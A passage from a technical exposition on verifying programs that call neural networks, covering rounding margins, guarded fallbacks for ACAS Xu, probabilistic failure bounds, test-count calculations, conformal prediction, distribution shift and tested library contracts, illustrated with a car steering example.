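Murray solves this by computing a proven margin. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant. He therefore uses the real-number network's constant and separately bounds how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the permitted neighbourhood. The winning class must lead by enough to cover both the change allowed by the constant and the rounding error. This applies the η repair inside a classifier. The method certified fewer images, but the drop was small on every dataset except CIFAR10, where measuring the network at higher precision recovered most of the loss. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

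Another option is to make the verifier copy the deployed computation. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are reliable if they follow the same order, precision and rounding as the deployed code. This works only if the computer always performs the additions in one known order, and graphics processors often do not.

For networks with very few inputs, Jia and Rinard's *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes the simpler method of rounding the inputs to a grid before the call and checking every grid point. Each point can be checked just by running the network, and if the check uses the deployed code on the deployed hardware, it automatically includes the network's rounding errors.

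For the car, we can calculate how coarse the grid can be. Rounding a reading to a grid with spacing g adds an error of up to g/2, which acts like extra sensor error. The two sensor errors together count three times in the proof, so the network's error must be below 1.25 − 1.5g. With g = 0.5, there are 14 possible readings from −3.25 to 3.25, which make 196 pairs, and the network must be within 0.5 of the ideal at each one. With g = 0.1, there are 4,356 pairs and the limit rises to 1.1. Each check takes a fraction of a second and needs no network verifier. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Racetrack's network has 14 inputs, and ten values for each would give 10¹⁴ points.

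### When the verifier answers "unknown"

So far the contract has covered every permitted input, though not quite exactly. A verifier may instead prove it exactly for some inputs and return "unknown" for others. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a sign classifier whose score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and whose score for "yield" lies between 2 and 4. The ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which score is higher. Splitting the problem further could settle this but may take exponentially long, so some verifiers stop at a given depth and return "unknown".

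Marzari and colleagues suggest weakening the postcondition in such cases. If the analysis can't separate "stop" from "yield" but rules out every ordinary sign, it has still proved that the answer is a safety-critical sign. This weaker contract is sufficient if the program slows the car down for both signs and the safety proof needs only that.

The alternative is to keep the postcondition and find the inputs whose outputs satisfy it. The set of all such inputs is called the postcondition's preimage. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so preimage approximation looks for a simpler region R inside it. This under-approximation is safe to use because it only leaves out some good inputs, whereas an over-approximation would include inputs for which the contract fails.

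Bounds that a verifier already computes can provide such a region. Suppose that for readings x between 2 and 3.25, and every permitted y, the verifier proves that the car network's output exceeds the ideal by at most 0.4x + 0.05. At x = 3.25 this bound is 1.35, which is above the contract's limit of 1.25, so the verifier cannot prove the contract for the whole range and returns "unknown". But the bound is below 1.25 whenever x is below 3, so it proves half of the contract for x from 2 up to 3, and a similar lower bound can prove the other half. The method then splits off the range from 3 to 3.25, computes tighter bounds there, and repeats until it has covered enough or run out of time. The result is a list of regions, each described by a few linear inequalities.

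If nothing else changes, this smaller region becomes the precondition, and the program's proof must show that every input lies inside it. The car's proof can't show this, because strong wind and sensor errors can produce readings near 3.25, which lie outside the region. Something else must handle the remaining inputs.

### A guard with a fallback

The program can test each input before the call, use the network only if the input is in R, and otherwise use conventional code:

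```
def guarded(i):
    if i in R:
        return network(i)
    return fallback(i)
```

Let P be the contract's precondition and Q its postcondition. To prove the contract for the guarded function, it is enough to prove two statements:

- **Network:** if P(i) holds and i is in R, then Q(i, network(i)) holds.
- **Fallback:** if P(i) holds and i is not in R, then Q(i, fallback(i)) holds.

Together they imply that Q(i, guarded(i)) holds for every i that satisfies P. This is the ordinary proof rule for an if-statement. The verifier proves the first statement, and conventional program verification proves the second. The caller's proof relies only on the contract, so it does not change, and the program can switch between the network and the fallback at any step.

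For the car, the fallback can return y − 2x, which has no error, so the car may not need a network. A guard makes sense when the network has some advantage that the contract does not measure, such as giving a smoother ride or using less memory.

Some fallbacks don't satisfy the contract. An emergency stop, for example, ends the drive instead of keeping the car driving safely as the network would. The proof then needs a second invariant that describes when stopping is safe, and must show that this invariant holds whenever the guard rejects an input. A guard is useless if it rejects inputs only when the car is too close to an obstacle to stop.

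The test for R must also be correct in the deployed arithmetic. If rounding moves an input across the boundary of R before the test, the program may call the network on an input that nobody verified. Shrinking R by at least the largest possible rounding error prevents this.

### Replacing most of a lookup table

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-developed use of such a guard. The ACAS Xu system looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers shrank it by a factor of about 180. A current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Small networks can approximate the table, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found the early networks unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight.

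*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposed a hybrid design, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) describes in detail. The design divides the input space into boxes whose edges are the lookup table's grid values. For each box, a verifier checks that every piece of advice the network can give there is consistent with the table. DeepPoly checks the boxes first, and two slower solvers try those it leaves undecided. The program keeps the table entries for any box that remains unproved. In flight, it first checks whether the current input falls in one of these boxes, and calls the network only if it does not.

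Checking the network's output would not have worked here. The contract requires the output to agree with the table, so the check would require the full table, which the network is supposed to replace. The input guard needs only the part of the table covering inputs for which agreement is unproved.

In the two best configurations, the stored entries took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, but the networks needed about 122 and 218 megabytes. The test also covered only part of the problem, using 304,000 boxes with both aircraft speeds and the time to closest approach fixed.

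Christensen and colleagues built a successor for two simplified open-source systems, one that gives horizontal advice and one that gives vertical advice. They ran the networks on every grid point instead of verifying boxes, and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

| System | Grid points checked | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of stored entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
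| Horizontal | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The stored entries correct every mistake at a grid point, so a less accurate network needs more memory, but the system remains correct at those points. In the vertical system, an error rate of 2.23% requires about 800,000 stored entries, which take up over 99% of the system's memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would cut the total from 223 to about 20 MiB. But they warn that the real ACAS X systems have many more states, so versions for those systems would be considerably larger.

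The guarantee is also weaker than the one in the box design. Damour and colleagues' verifier covers every input in a proved box, while the successor guarantees the advice only at grid points and rounds each real input to the nearest one. The original table-based systems interpolate between grid points, so the new system can give different advice there. For the car, we could show that rounding uses up a known share of the safety margin. Christensen and colleagues offer no such calculation and leave coverage between the points to future work. Their check covers the network's floating-point errors only if the aircraft's computer reproduces the results of the workstation that ran the check. Otherwise, the ranking of two pieces of advice with nearly equal scores could be reversed.

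The ACAS designs have a trusted fallback because the table existed before the networks. When a complete table exists, a network may not be the best way to compress it. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, stores the tables as decision diagrams, a compact representation of yes-or-no functions. The diagrams reproduce every entry exactly, so they need neither a guard nor a fallback, and engineers can check safety properties on them directly. Engineers have no such table to compress or fall back on for a network that reads camera images.

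## What follows when the contract holds only with high probability?

When a camera replaces the car's position sensor, the network that reads the images must estimate the car's position to within 0.25 metres. Nobody can prove that it does so for every image, but engineers can test its estimates against measured positions and show that larger errors are rare. The contract then has a failure probability δ for each call.

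The program's proof assumes that every call to the network meets the contract. It still applies to any run in which they all do, so we only need to calculate how likely a run is to contain a call that violates the contract.

### Adding failure probabilities

The simplest calculation uses the union bound: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, built a proof system on this fact. It gives a piece of code c a precondition Φ and a postcondition Ψ, as a contract does, and adds a number β:

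⊢β c : Φ ⇒ Ψ

This means that from every starting state that satisfies Φ, the chance that c ends in a state violating Ψ is at most β. If c₁ leads from Φ to Θ with failure probability β₁, and c₂ leads from Θ to Ψ with failure probability β₂, then running c₁ and then c₂ leads from Φ to Ψ with failure probability at most β₁ + β₂. An if-statement's failure probability is at most the larger of its branches' failure probabilities, because only one branch runs. A loop that runs at most k times, with failure probability β each time, has failure probability at most k · β.

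The conditions Φ and Ψ do not mention probability, so existing tools can handle most of the proof. Barthe and colleagues show how to replace each random step with a procedure that guarantees the step's postcondition and adds the step's failure probability to an extra variable. An ordinary proof then shows that the variable ends at or below the permitted total. For the car, each camera call would add δ to the variable, and the proof that the car stays on the road would not change. The 2021 paper *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* extends the logic to programs that pass functions to other functions.

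Suppose a trip takes 1,000 camera calls and δ is 0.0001. The chance that some call violates the contract is at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, so the car stays on the road for the whole trip with probability at least 0.9. That guarantee is too weak for a car, even though the network fails on only one image in 10,000. To lower the bound on the chance of a violation to 0.001, δ must be at most 0.000001.

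The real risk of leaving the road may be far below 0.1. Some violations are harmless, such as a reading that is off by 0.3 metres when there is no wind. Failures may also cluster. Suppose one trip in 10,000 takes place in heavy snow, and the network misreads every image on that trip and none on the others. Then δ is 0.0001, but the chance that a trip contains a failure is also only 0.0001. The union bound holds either way, because it requires no assumption about how failures are related. For the same reason, it is no lower when failures are known to be independent, and Barthe and colleagues say their logic does not support reasoning about independence.

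### Multiplying reliabilities

An alternative is to multiply the probabilities of success. *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware* (Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard, 2013) does this in Rely, a programming language for chips that save energy by allowing occasional wrong results. Each operation has a reliability, the probability that it executes correctly, and the probability that a run contains no error is the product of its operations' reliabilities.

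Their main example is a video encoder's search through 20 blocks of 16 × 16 pixels for the one most similar to a given block. Each unreliable operation is correct with probability 1 − 10⁻⁷, and checking one block takes 2,564 of them, so the whole search takes 51,280. Multiplying their probabilities of being correct gives about 0.994885, which exceeds the 0.99 that the programmer asked for. Subtracting the sum of the failure probabilities from 1 would give 0.994872, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

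It also makes little difference for the car's 1,000 calls, where the product is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905, compared with 0.9 from the sum. The difference grows on longer trips. After 10,000 calls the sum reaches 1 and no longer gives a useful bound, but the product still guarantees success with probability of about 0.37.

But the product, unlike the sum, needs an assumption about how the failures are related. Suppose two calls each fail with probability 0.1 and never both fail in the same run. The chance that both succeed is 0.8, as the sum gives, while the product gives 0.81, which is too high. The product is correct if the failures are independent, and it is also a safe lower bound if each call fails with probability at most δ given that all earlier calls succeeded.

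Rely gets this from its hardware model, in which each operation has a fixed reliability regardless of what happened before it. It does not assume that the program's variables are independent. If a function reads x and y, the analysis uses their joint reliability, the probability that both are correct, without splitting it into separate factors for x and y.

Rely also defines failure more strictly than a contract does. Under Rely, a value is correct only if it equals the one that perfect hardware would have computed, and the analysis ignores cases in which a faulty run still gets the right value by luck. The car's contract accepts any reading within 0.25 metres.

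Neither method gives a useful guarantee for loops without a fixed limit. If an unreliable operation updates a variable from its previous value on every pass, Rely sets that variable's reliability to zero. The union-bound logic needs a limit on the number of passes, which *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) describes as an integer whose initial value bounds the number of iterations. The car's proof had no time limit when the contract was exact, but with any fixed δ above zero, the guarantee weakens with every call. At δ = 0.000001, the guaranteed chance of success falls below one half after about 693,000 calls, which is 19 hours of driving at ten calls per second.

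### What δ has to mean inside a loop

In a loop, each image depends on where the earlier outputs sent the car, so the calls do not all draw their inputs from one fixed distribution. To see what the sum needs, let Fᵢ be the event that call i violates the contract. A run that contains a failure has exactly one first failure, so

P(some failure) = Σ P(no failure before call i, and Fᵢ) ≤ Σ P(Fᵢ | no failure before call i).

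Each δ must therefore be conditional on no earlier failure. Until a call fails, the program's invariant holds, so the car is on the road and its readings are in the permitted range. After a failure, the car may be off the road, taking images of scenes that nobody tested, but the bound has already counted that run as failed, so δ need not cover those images. It must still hold for the images that the car takes at step i on trips with no earlier failure, which may differ from the test images.

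The logic of Barthe and colleagues requires more, since β must hold from every state that satisfies the precondition. A network is deterministic, so if the state already includes the image, the call's failure probability is either 0 or 1. To use the logic, we have to move the random step earlier, so that the state contains the car's position and taking a picture selects one image at random from those possible at that position. δ must then hold at every position on the road. A test that mixes positions measures only the average failure rate, which can be low even if the network always fails in one narrow strip of the road. This matters if the controller tends to keep the car in that strip.

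An average also treats every moment of a trip alike. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) instead uses monitors that estimate during the run how likely each assumption of a proof is to hold at that moment. The method combines these estimates by multiplying them or taking a weighted average. In tests on a mountain car (a standard control problem) and an underwater vehicle, both with network controllers, the combined estimate predicted safety better than the individual monitors did. Its accuracy depends on several conditions, including that violating an assumption usually leads to a failure.

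### How many tests, and how much confidence

Suppose the network passes n tests on inputs drawn independently from the right distribution, without a failure. If its true failure probability were δ or more, the chance of this would be at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below δ, we need (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires about 3/δ tests.

| Calls in a run | Permitted chance of a failure in the run | δ for each call | Tests needed without a failure |
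|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 3 million |
| 36,000 (an hour at ten per second) | 0.001 | 0.000000028 | 108 million |

If the rule for passing permits one failure, the 3 million tests become about 4.7 million.

We count the 5% once and δ at each of the 1,000 calls. The 5% is the chance that an inadequate network passes the test campaign by luck. Once the campaign is over, the claim that the failure probability is below 0.000001 is either true or false, and later calls don't change that. With 95% confidence, the probability that a run contains a failure is therefore at most 0.001. We would count the 5% at every call only if engineers ran a new campaign before each one.

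A program that calls several networks needs a test campaign for each, and the chances of a misleading campaign add up. Five campaigns at 95% confidence give an overall confidence of only 75%. For 95% overall, each campaign needs 99%, which raises the number of tests from 3/δ to 4.6/δ. The number of tests grows only logarithmically as the chance of a misleading campaign shrinks, whereas making δ ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests. The car warrants higher confidence, because a 5% chance that the guarantee is void is fifty times the risk that the guarantee permits. Confidence of 99.9% would take 6.9 million tests.

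Engineers could instead test whole trips. About 3,000 trips without a violation show with 95% confidence that the chance of a violation on a trip is below 0.001. At 1,000 calls per trip, that is again 3 million calls, so the contract doesn't reduce testing here. Testing whole trips also accounts for the condition on earlier failures, because the program produces the images. But the result applies only to that program and that trip length, while a δ measured for each position can remain valid if the steering code changes.

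### Dividing an error budget

So far the program has called one network and δ has been whatever the tests could show. Bastani (2021), in *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching*, starts instead from a permitted failure probability for the whole program and divides it among the components. (Bastani's ε is the δ used here, and his δ is one minus the confidence.)

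A sketch is a program with gaps in it. The gaps here are thresholds. Each component returns its network's answer only if the network's own score for that answer is above a threshold, and otherwise returns "unknown", which makes the whole program return "unknown". The guarantee is that, with high probability, the program returns either the right answer or "unknown". Some setting always achieves this, however bad the network is, because the thresholds can be so high that the program never answers. The aim is to meet the guarantee while answering as often as possible. Bastani's tool, StatCoder, works in four steps:

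1. A conventional synthesiser finds a program that would be correct if the networks were perfect, using a few examples of inputs and outputs.
2. An analysis counts how often each component can run. If component f can run n_f times and gets a failure probability of δ_f, the sum of all the products n_f · δ_f must not exceed the program's δ.
3. The tool tries several divisions that satisfy this rule, sets the thresholds for each using half of the labelled data, and keeps the division that returns "unknown" least often.
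4. It sets the final thresholds using the other half. The statistical guarantee would not hold if the same data had also chosen the division.

One of Bastani's example programs takes a number x and a list of up to three numbers, all as images, and adds up the list entries that are at least x. Its three components read x, read a list entry, and compare two numbers. Each can run three times, so dividing a total δ of 0.05 equally gives each component 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The contract for reading list entries also allows some error in the value. If each reading may be off by 2, the sum of three may be off by 6, which is the permitted total. A small error could also reverse a comparison, so the comparing component returns "unknown" when the two numbers are too close.

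To set a threshold, the tool needs to know how many of the n labelled examples it may get wrong. This is the largest k for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) δⁱ (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 1 − confidence,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The left-hand side is the chance of seeing k or fewer mistakes if the true failure probability is δ. With k = 0, this is the 3/δ rule again. With 2,500 examples, δ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, k is 106, so the threshold can be far less strict than one that allows no mistakes.

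Bastani tested 20 programs on lists of handwritten digits, with a permitted failure probability of 5% and 95% confidence. The table gives averages over all 20.

| Method | Returned "unknown" | Returned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| StatCoder | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Equal division of the budget | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| No mistakes allowed when setting thresholds | 41.5% | 0.0% |

How the permitted error is divided can determine whether a program is usable. Two of the programs always returned "unknown" under an equal division but almost never did under StatCoder's, with the same networks and the same total. StatCoder's programs returned wrong answers at most 2.6% of the time, about half of the permitted 5%.

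For real photographs and a standard object detector, Bastani had to relax the permitted failure probability to 20% and the confidence to 80%. A program that counts people returned "unknown" for 5.4% of inputs and a wrong answer for 12.4%. A program that finds people near a car returned "unknown" for 90.1%. Choosing how to divide the permitted failure probability among components made no difference to these programs, probably because each has only one network component.

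The same method can speed up a program by combining two networks. The program first runs a fast, less accurate network on each image, then calls a slow, accurate one only if the fast one's output indicates that the object might be there. On a set of labelled photographs, the slow network alone took 82.6 minutes, more than four times as long as the combination. The threshold limits how often the fast network rejects an image that the slow one would have accepted.

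Bastani also shows that a failure probability can mean two things. Suppose a program must report a person whenever an image contains one, and 1% of images do. A program that never reports anyone fails on only 1% of all images, but it fails on every image that contains a person. For a car that must avoid pedestrians, only the failure rate among images with people is useful. That rate is harder to establish because few of the test images contain people.

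The budget rule needs a limit on how often each component runs, so StatCoder unrolls loops up to a maximum list length. If the length has no known limit, Bastani suggests choosing one that inputs rarely exceed and reserving half of the budget for the inputs that do. This works for lists but not for a loop that runs indefinitely.

### Passing sets of answers through a program

Returning "unknown" whenever one component is uncertain discards everything. If a network cannot distinguish a 3 from an 8, the program could instead continue with both. Conformal prediction supports this by modifying a model to output a set of labels that contains the true label with high probability (Zhang, Li and Bastani, *Conformal Structured Prediction*, 2025).

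Ramalingam, Park and Bastani extended this to whole programs in 2024 with a method called compositional conformal prediction. It treats each set of labels as an abstract value and uses abstract interpretation to pass the sets through the program. *Quasar* (2025) implements the method in a programming language for code that AI models write. In its example, a program queries another model about parts of an image with the question "Does this have alcohol?", and each reply is a subset of {yes, no}. If the replies for three parts are {yes}, {yes, no} and {no}, a program that counts the parts with alcohol gets {1, 2}. If the program then branches on whether the count is at least 2, the analysis follows both branches and combines their results.

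The sets come from thresholds, as in Bastani's method, but the calibration works on the whole program. *Quasar* scales all the thresholds together by a single number τ, chosen using labelled examples that were not used in training. With 99 labelled runs, for example, the standard approach is to find how far τ must loosen the thresholds in each run before the program's final set contains the right answer, then choose the 90th smallest of these values. A new run of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it needs no more loosening than the chosen τ provides. *Quasar* reports that the method met a target error rate of 10% in tests on 100 random splits of the data.

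This calculation measures failure on the program's final answer, so it does not add failure probabilities. If two components usually fail together, the calibration data already reflects that. *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023) reports that calibrating each model separately was not enough when one model's output feeds the next, and that calibrating the whole system came closer to the target error rates.

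The drawback is that the calibration applies to only one program. Editing the code means calibrating τ again with labelled runs of the new version, whereas a contract's δ would still apply. The 90% is also an average over both the choice of calibration runs and the new runs. Bastani's guarantee separates the two, so a user can ask for 99% confidence that the failure probability on new runs is below 5%.

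The sets can also grow until they are useless. If the set for each of 20 replies is {yes, no}, the number of yes replies can be anything from 0 to 20, and the list of replies has over a million possible values. The analysis itself can add to this growth if it doesn't track how variables are related, as happened in the interval analyses of the tank and the car.

A program that always returns every possible answer meets any error-rate target, so the error rate means little without the size of the sets of answers it returns. For this reason, *Quasar* reports the proportion of uncertain answers alongside the errors, much as Bastani reports how often a program returns "unknown". Zhang and colleagues warn that for complex outputs such as generated text, the sets "might include a large number of labels".

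### Proving a failure probability

All the values of δ so far came from samples. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out to prove one instead. Their property limits the network's sensitivity to its input by a Lipschitz constant k. Networks rarely satisfy a tight limit everywhere, so Mangal and colleagues require it only for most pairs of nearby inputs:

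P( ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖ given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is the network, x and x′ are independent draws from the input distribution, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. In words, if two random inputs are within r of each other, their outputs are very likely to be at most k times as far apart as the inputs. With δ = 0 and no limit on r, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

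A proof needs an exact description of the input distribution. Mangal and colleagues use a generative model, a second network g that turns random numbers z into realistic inputs such as images. Running g and then f gives a program whose only randomness is z, which follows a standard normal distribution. The analysis then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a box of values for z.
2. Compute a box that contains everything g can output for those values.
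3. Compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f within that second box.
4. If the bound is at most k, add the probability of the box of z values to a running total.

The aim is to raise the total enough to prove the property. Boxes make step 4 easy, because the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. Mangal and colleagues implemented the analysis of a single box and measured how much computation it required, but only sketched the search over boxes.

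This method needs no test sample, so its result has no confidence level attached. But the result depends on how well g represents real inputs. If g never produces a snow-covered road, such roads have probability zero in the proof. The same objection applied to using a trained network as a specification. Covering enough probability also gets harder as z gains coordinates. The box from −1 to 1 in every coordinate contains 68% of the probability when z is a single number, but only 2% when z has ten coordinates. Larger boxes contain more, but they loosen the bounds in steps 2 and 3.

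The property also does not transfer directly to a loop. It concerns two independent draws that happen to be close, whereas two successive camera images are close because the car has moved only a short distance. A high probability that the property holds for independent draws does not imply a high probability that it holds for successive images.

### When somebody chooses the input

A guarantee that holds with high probability over a distribution of inputs gives no protection against someone who chooses the input. Suppose the camera network violates its contract with probability δ = 0.000001, and all the failures come from one pattern of marks on the road. In ordinary driving, the car sees that pattern in one image in a million. But someone who knows about the pattern can paint it on a road, and then every call there fails. The union bound still holds, but it must use a failure probability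 of 1 for those calls.

The union-bound logic can handle some adversaries. One algorithm that Barthe and colleagues verify answers a series of queries about a private database and adds random noise for privacy. The person asking can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The proof allows a failure probability of β/(Q + 1) for the set-up and for each of the Q queries, which adds up to β. This works because the algorithm generates fresh noise after the person has chosen the query, so the person cannot anticipate the noise. With a network, the only randomness is in the input, and an adversary who chooses the input removes that randomness.

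Rare failures can also be easy to find deliberately. Jia and Rinard searched for finely adjusted images that exploit rounding errors and found many, although an ordinary test campaign would be very unlikely to include such images.

A network verifier can restore some protection if the adversary can make only small changes to an image. Engineers could draw images at random, use the verifier to check whether the network's answer is correct and stays the same under every permitted change, and count each image without such a proof as a failure. The resulting δ covers both the random choice of image and the worst permitted change to it, but it is much larger than a δ from ordinary testing. One image classifier in the 2026 verification competition was correct and provably stable on 66.0% of test images, so its δ would be about 0.34, and the union bound would exceed 1 after three calls.

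## Does a tested contract hold on the inputs the program produces?

Even without an adversary, the camera network can fail more often on the road than it did in testing, because its outputs steer the car and so change the mix of images it receives.

Errors that satisfy the contract can cause such a shift. Suppose the camera network always reads the position 0.2 metres too low, which the contract allows, and the steering network is perfect. The car's next position is c − 2a + b + d, where c is the steering network's error, a and b are the last two reading errors and d is the change in the wind. With c = 0 and a = b = −0.2, this is 0.2 + d. If d is equally likely to be anything from −0.3 to 0.3, the car soon settles into a strip from −0.1 to 0.5 metres and stays there. If the test images came evenly from the whole 6-metre road, only a tenth of them show the view from that strip.

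After retraining, the network might read 0.2 metres too high instead, and the car would drive in a different strip. The failure rate measured on the old test images could then be lower than the rate in use for one network and higher for the other.

### Correcting for the shift

Let D(i) be the probability of input i in testing and U(i) its probability in use. Suppose no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, so U(i) ≤ r · D(i) for every i. If V is the set of inputs on which the network violates its contract, then

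P(violation in use) = Σ U(i) ≤ r · Σ D(i) = rδ,

where both sums run over the inputs in V. In the example, r is 10, provided that the images from any one position vary in the same way in use as in testing. With δ = 0.0001, each call then fails with probability at most 0.001. Over 1,000 calls the union bound reaches 1, which is no guarantee at all.

This correction can be realistic as well as cautious. If all the failures occur in the car's strip, the network fails on one image in 1,000 there. If those failures are also independent, about 63% of trips contain at least one, whereas the uncorrected δ would give just under 10%.

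To get the total back to 0.1, δ must be 0.00001, which takes 300,000 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. Engineers could instead divide the road into ten strips and show that δ is at most 0.0001 in each. That takes about 530,000 tests, because each strip must be tested to a higher confidence, but the result holds however the car divides its time between the strips.

Finding r is usually the harder problem. We could calculate it here because the shift concerned only the car's position, but nobody can calculate how likely a particular camera image is. A finite r may also not exist. If a careful driver collected all the test images near the centre of the road, a view from 2 metres out has probability zero in testing, but a gust can push the car that far.

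Mixing sources of test images helps. If half come from the driver's trips and half are taken evenly across the road, r is at most 2 for a car whose images follow either pattern or any blend of the two. But this bound covers only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

### Why trying again may not help

A program could respond to a doubtful reading by taking another picture, but this helps only if something relevant has changed, for instance because a shadow has passed or the second picture comes from another camera. The network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same answer, and when the car is standing still, the second picture is almost identical to the first. Three failures in a row are then about as likely as one, whereas three independent attempts that each failed with probability 0.0001 would all fail only once in 10¹² cases.

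A loop can also get stuck on an input. Suppose a car waits at a junction until its network reports a clear road. If the network classifies a parked trailer as traffic, the car stays where it is and the next image shows the same trailer. The network then keeps receiving only this image, even if it was one in a million during testing.

### Contracts that hold for one program

One way to get test inputs with the right distribution is to let the program produce them. Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) study this approach for ordinary software in *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts*, where a short program calls a large library that is too complicated to verify. They look for library contracts that are strong enough to prove the calling program correct and that an automatic tester cannot refute in limited time.

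Their main example stores numbers in a set and then adds them up:

```
s = empty_set()
while more_input():
    v = any_integer()
    if v >= 0:
        s.insert(v)
total = 0
while not s.empty():
    total = total + s.remove()
assert total >= 0
```

The proof requires that `remove` never return a negative number here. A modular contract must hold for every possible caller, so it must include the precondition that the smallest number in the set is at least 0. The contract then guarantees that the number `remove` returns, and any numbers left in the set, are also at least 0. This contract can be stated simply only if the library has a method that returns the smallest number.

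A contextual contract has to hold only at one call site in one program. For example, it can state that this call to `remove` returns a number of at least 0. This is false for sets in general, but it holds here because this program never puts a negative number into its set. Nobody has to write a precondition, because the contract only has to hold on inputs that the program can produce.

Uppar and colleagues' tool, Dualis, finds the contracts and the loop invariants together:

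1. A solver proposes contracts and invariants that prove the program correct.
2. AFL++, a tool that generates test inputs, searches for a call that violates a proposed contract. It calls the library directly to test a modular contract and runs the whole program to test a contextual one.
3. If it finds a violation, the recorded inputs and outputs become an example that all later contracts must allow.
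4. The process repeats until the proof succeeds and AFL++ runs out of time without finding a violation.

The solver might begin with a contract that no behaviour can satisfy, which would make any program provable, but the first test would refute it. The solver also has to generalise from the examples, because if it only listed the behaviour seen so far, each new test would refute the contract and the process might never end.

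The researchers tried three ways of proposing contracts on 43 C++ programs, with libraries of 100 to 3,000 lines. HornICE, which learns decision trees, is the most conventional of the three. The table shows how many programs each method verified.

| Method | Modular contracts | Contextual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| HornICE | 19 | 21 |
| HornICE with conditions suggested by a language model | 25 | 28 |
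| Language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 38 | 41 |

SeaHorn, an established automatic verifier, succeeded on only 7 of the same programs. The language model's proposals do not have to be reliable, because the logic solver and the tester check them all. Uppar and colleagues examined, partly by hand, the contracts that Dualis accepted and found them all correct.

These programs had no bugs, so they could not show whether the method rejects faulty ones. The researchers made 30 faulty programs by adding a rare path to the code, such as one that inserts a negative number into the set. Testing the programs with AFL++ found none of the bugs. With modular contracts, Dualis rejected all 30 programs, but with contextual contracts it "proved" 11 of them correct. Direct tests of the library can insert negative numbers, whereas tests of the whole program never reached the rare path, so they did not expose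 the false contract.

### What carries over to a network

Contextual contracts would suit a camera network because they need no precondition, and nobody can write one for camera images. Engineers can let the program drive the car and check each of the network's readings against the car's measured position. The program's steering then determines the test images, so r is 1 as long as neither the program nor its surroundings change.

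The faulty programs show the drawback of this approach. If the car rarely strays 2 metres from the centre, tests that drive the car include few images from that distance, so a network that fails there may pass. A modular test would place the camera at every position.

The evidence that tested contracts are usually true does not apply to neural networks. Uppar and colleagues believe that a false contract would rarely both pass testing and be enough to prove a nontrivial program correct, though they want larger experiments to confirm this. Their argument is plausible for libraries, because people write them to follow simple rules. A trained network typically follows a rule on nearly all inputs but breaks it on a few. The camera's contract, for example, is strong enough for the proof and would pass many tests, but it is almost certainly false for some images.

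Code coverage is also not a meaningful measure of test quality for a network. AFL++ exercised on average 50% of the branches in the code under test, which indicates how much of a library's behaviour the tests reached. But a network performs the same additions and multiplications on every image, so a few images can exercise nearly all of its code. A tested contract for a network therefore needs a failure probability, which Dualis does not provide. AFL++ searches for violations instead of drawing inputs from a stated distribution, so a passed test gives no value for δ.

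### Replacing the network with its error rates

Another approach is to measure error rates separately for each state the system can be in, and to calculate how often each one will occur. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, the network that estimates a plane's position and heading on a taxiway. It divides position into five ranges and heading into three, and replaces the camera and network with a table of probabilities measured on test images. For example, when the plane was heading straight, TaxiNet reported "straight" for 67.5% of the images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%.

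The table, combined with simple models of the controller and the plane, gives a Markov chain, a system in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. A tool called PRISM then calculates the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

We can follow the published model by hand for two steps. The plane starts on the centre line, heading straight. With probability 0.27, TaxiNet's errors make the controller turn right, mostly because the network reports that the plane is heading left. The plane is now right of the centre and heading right, and another right turn would break the 35-degree limit. The controller makes that second turn almost only if TaxiNet reports both "centre" (probability 0.339) and "heading left" (0.107), which has a probability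 of about 0.036. Multiplying this by 0.27 gives about a 1% chance of turning too far within two steps.

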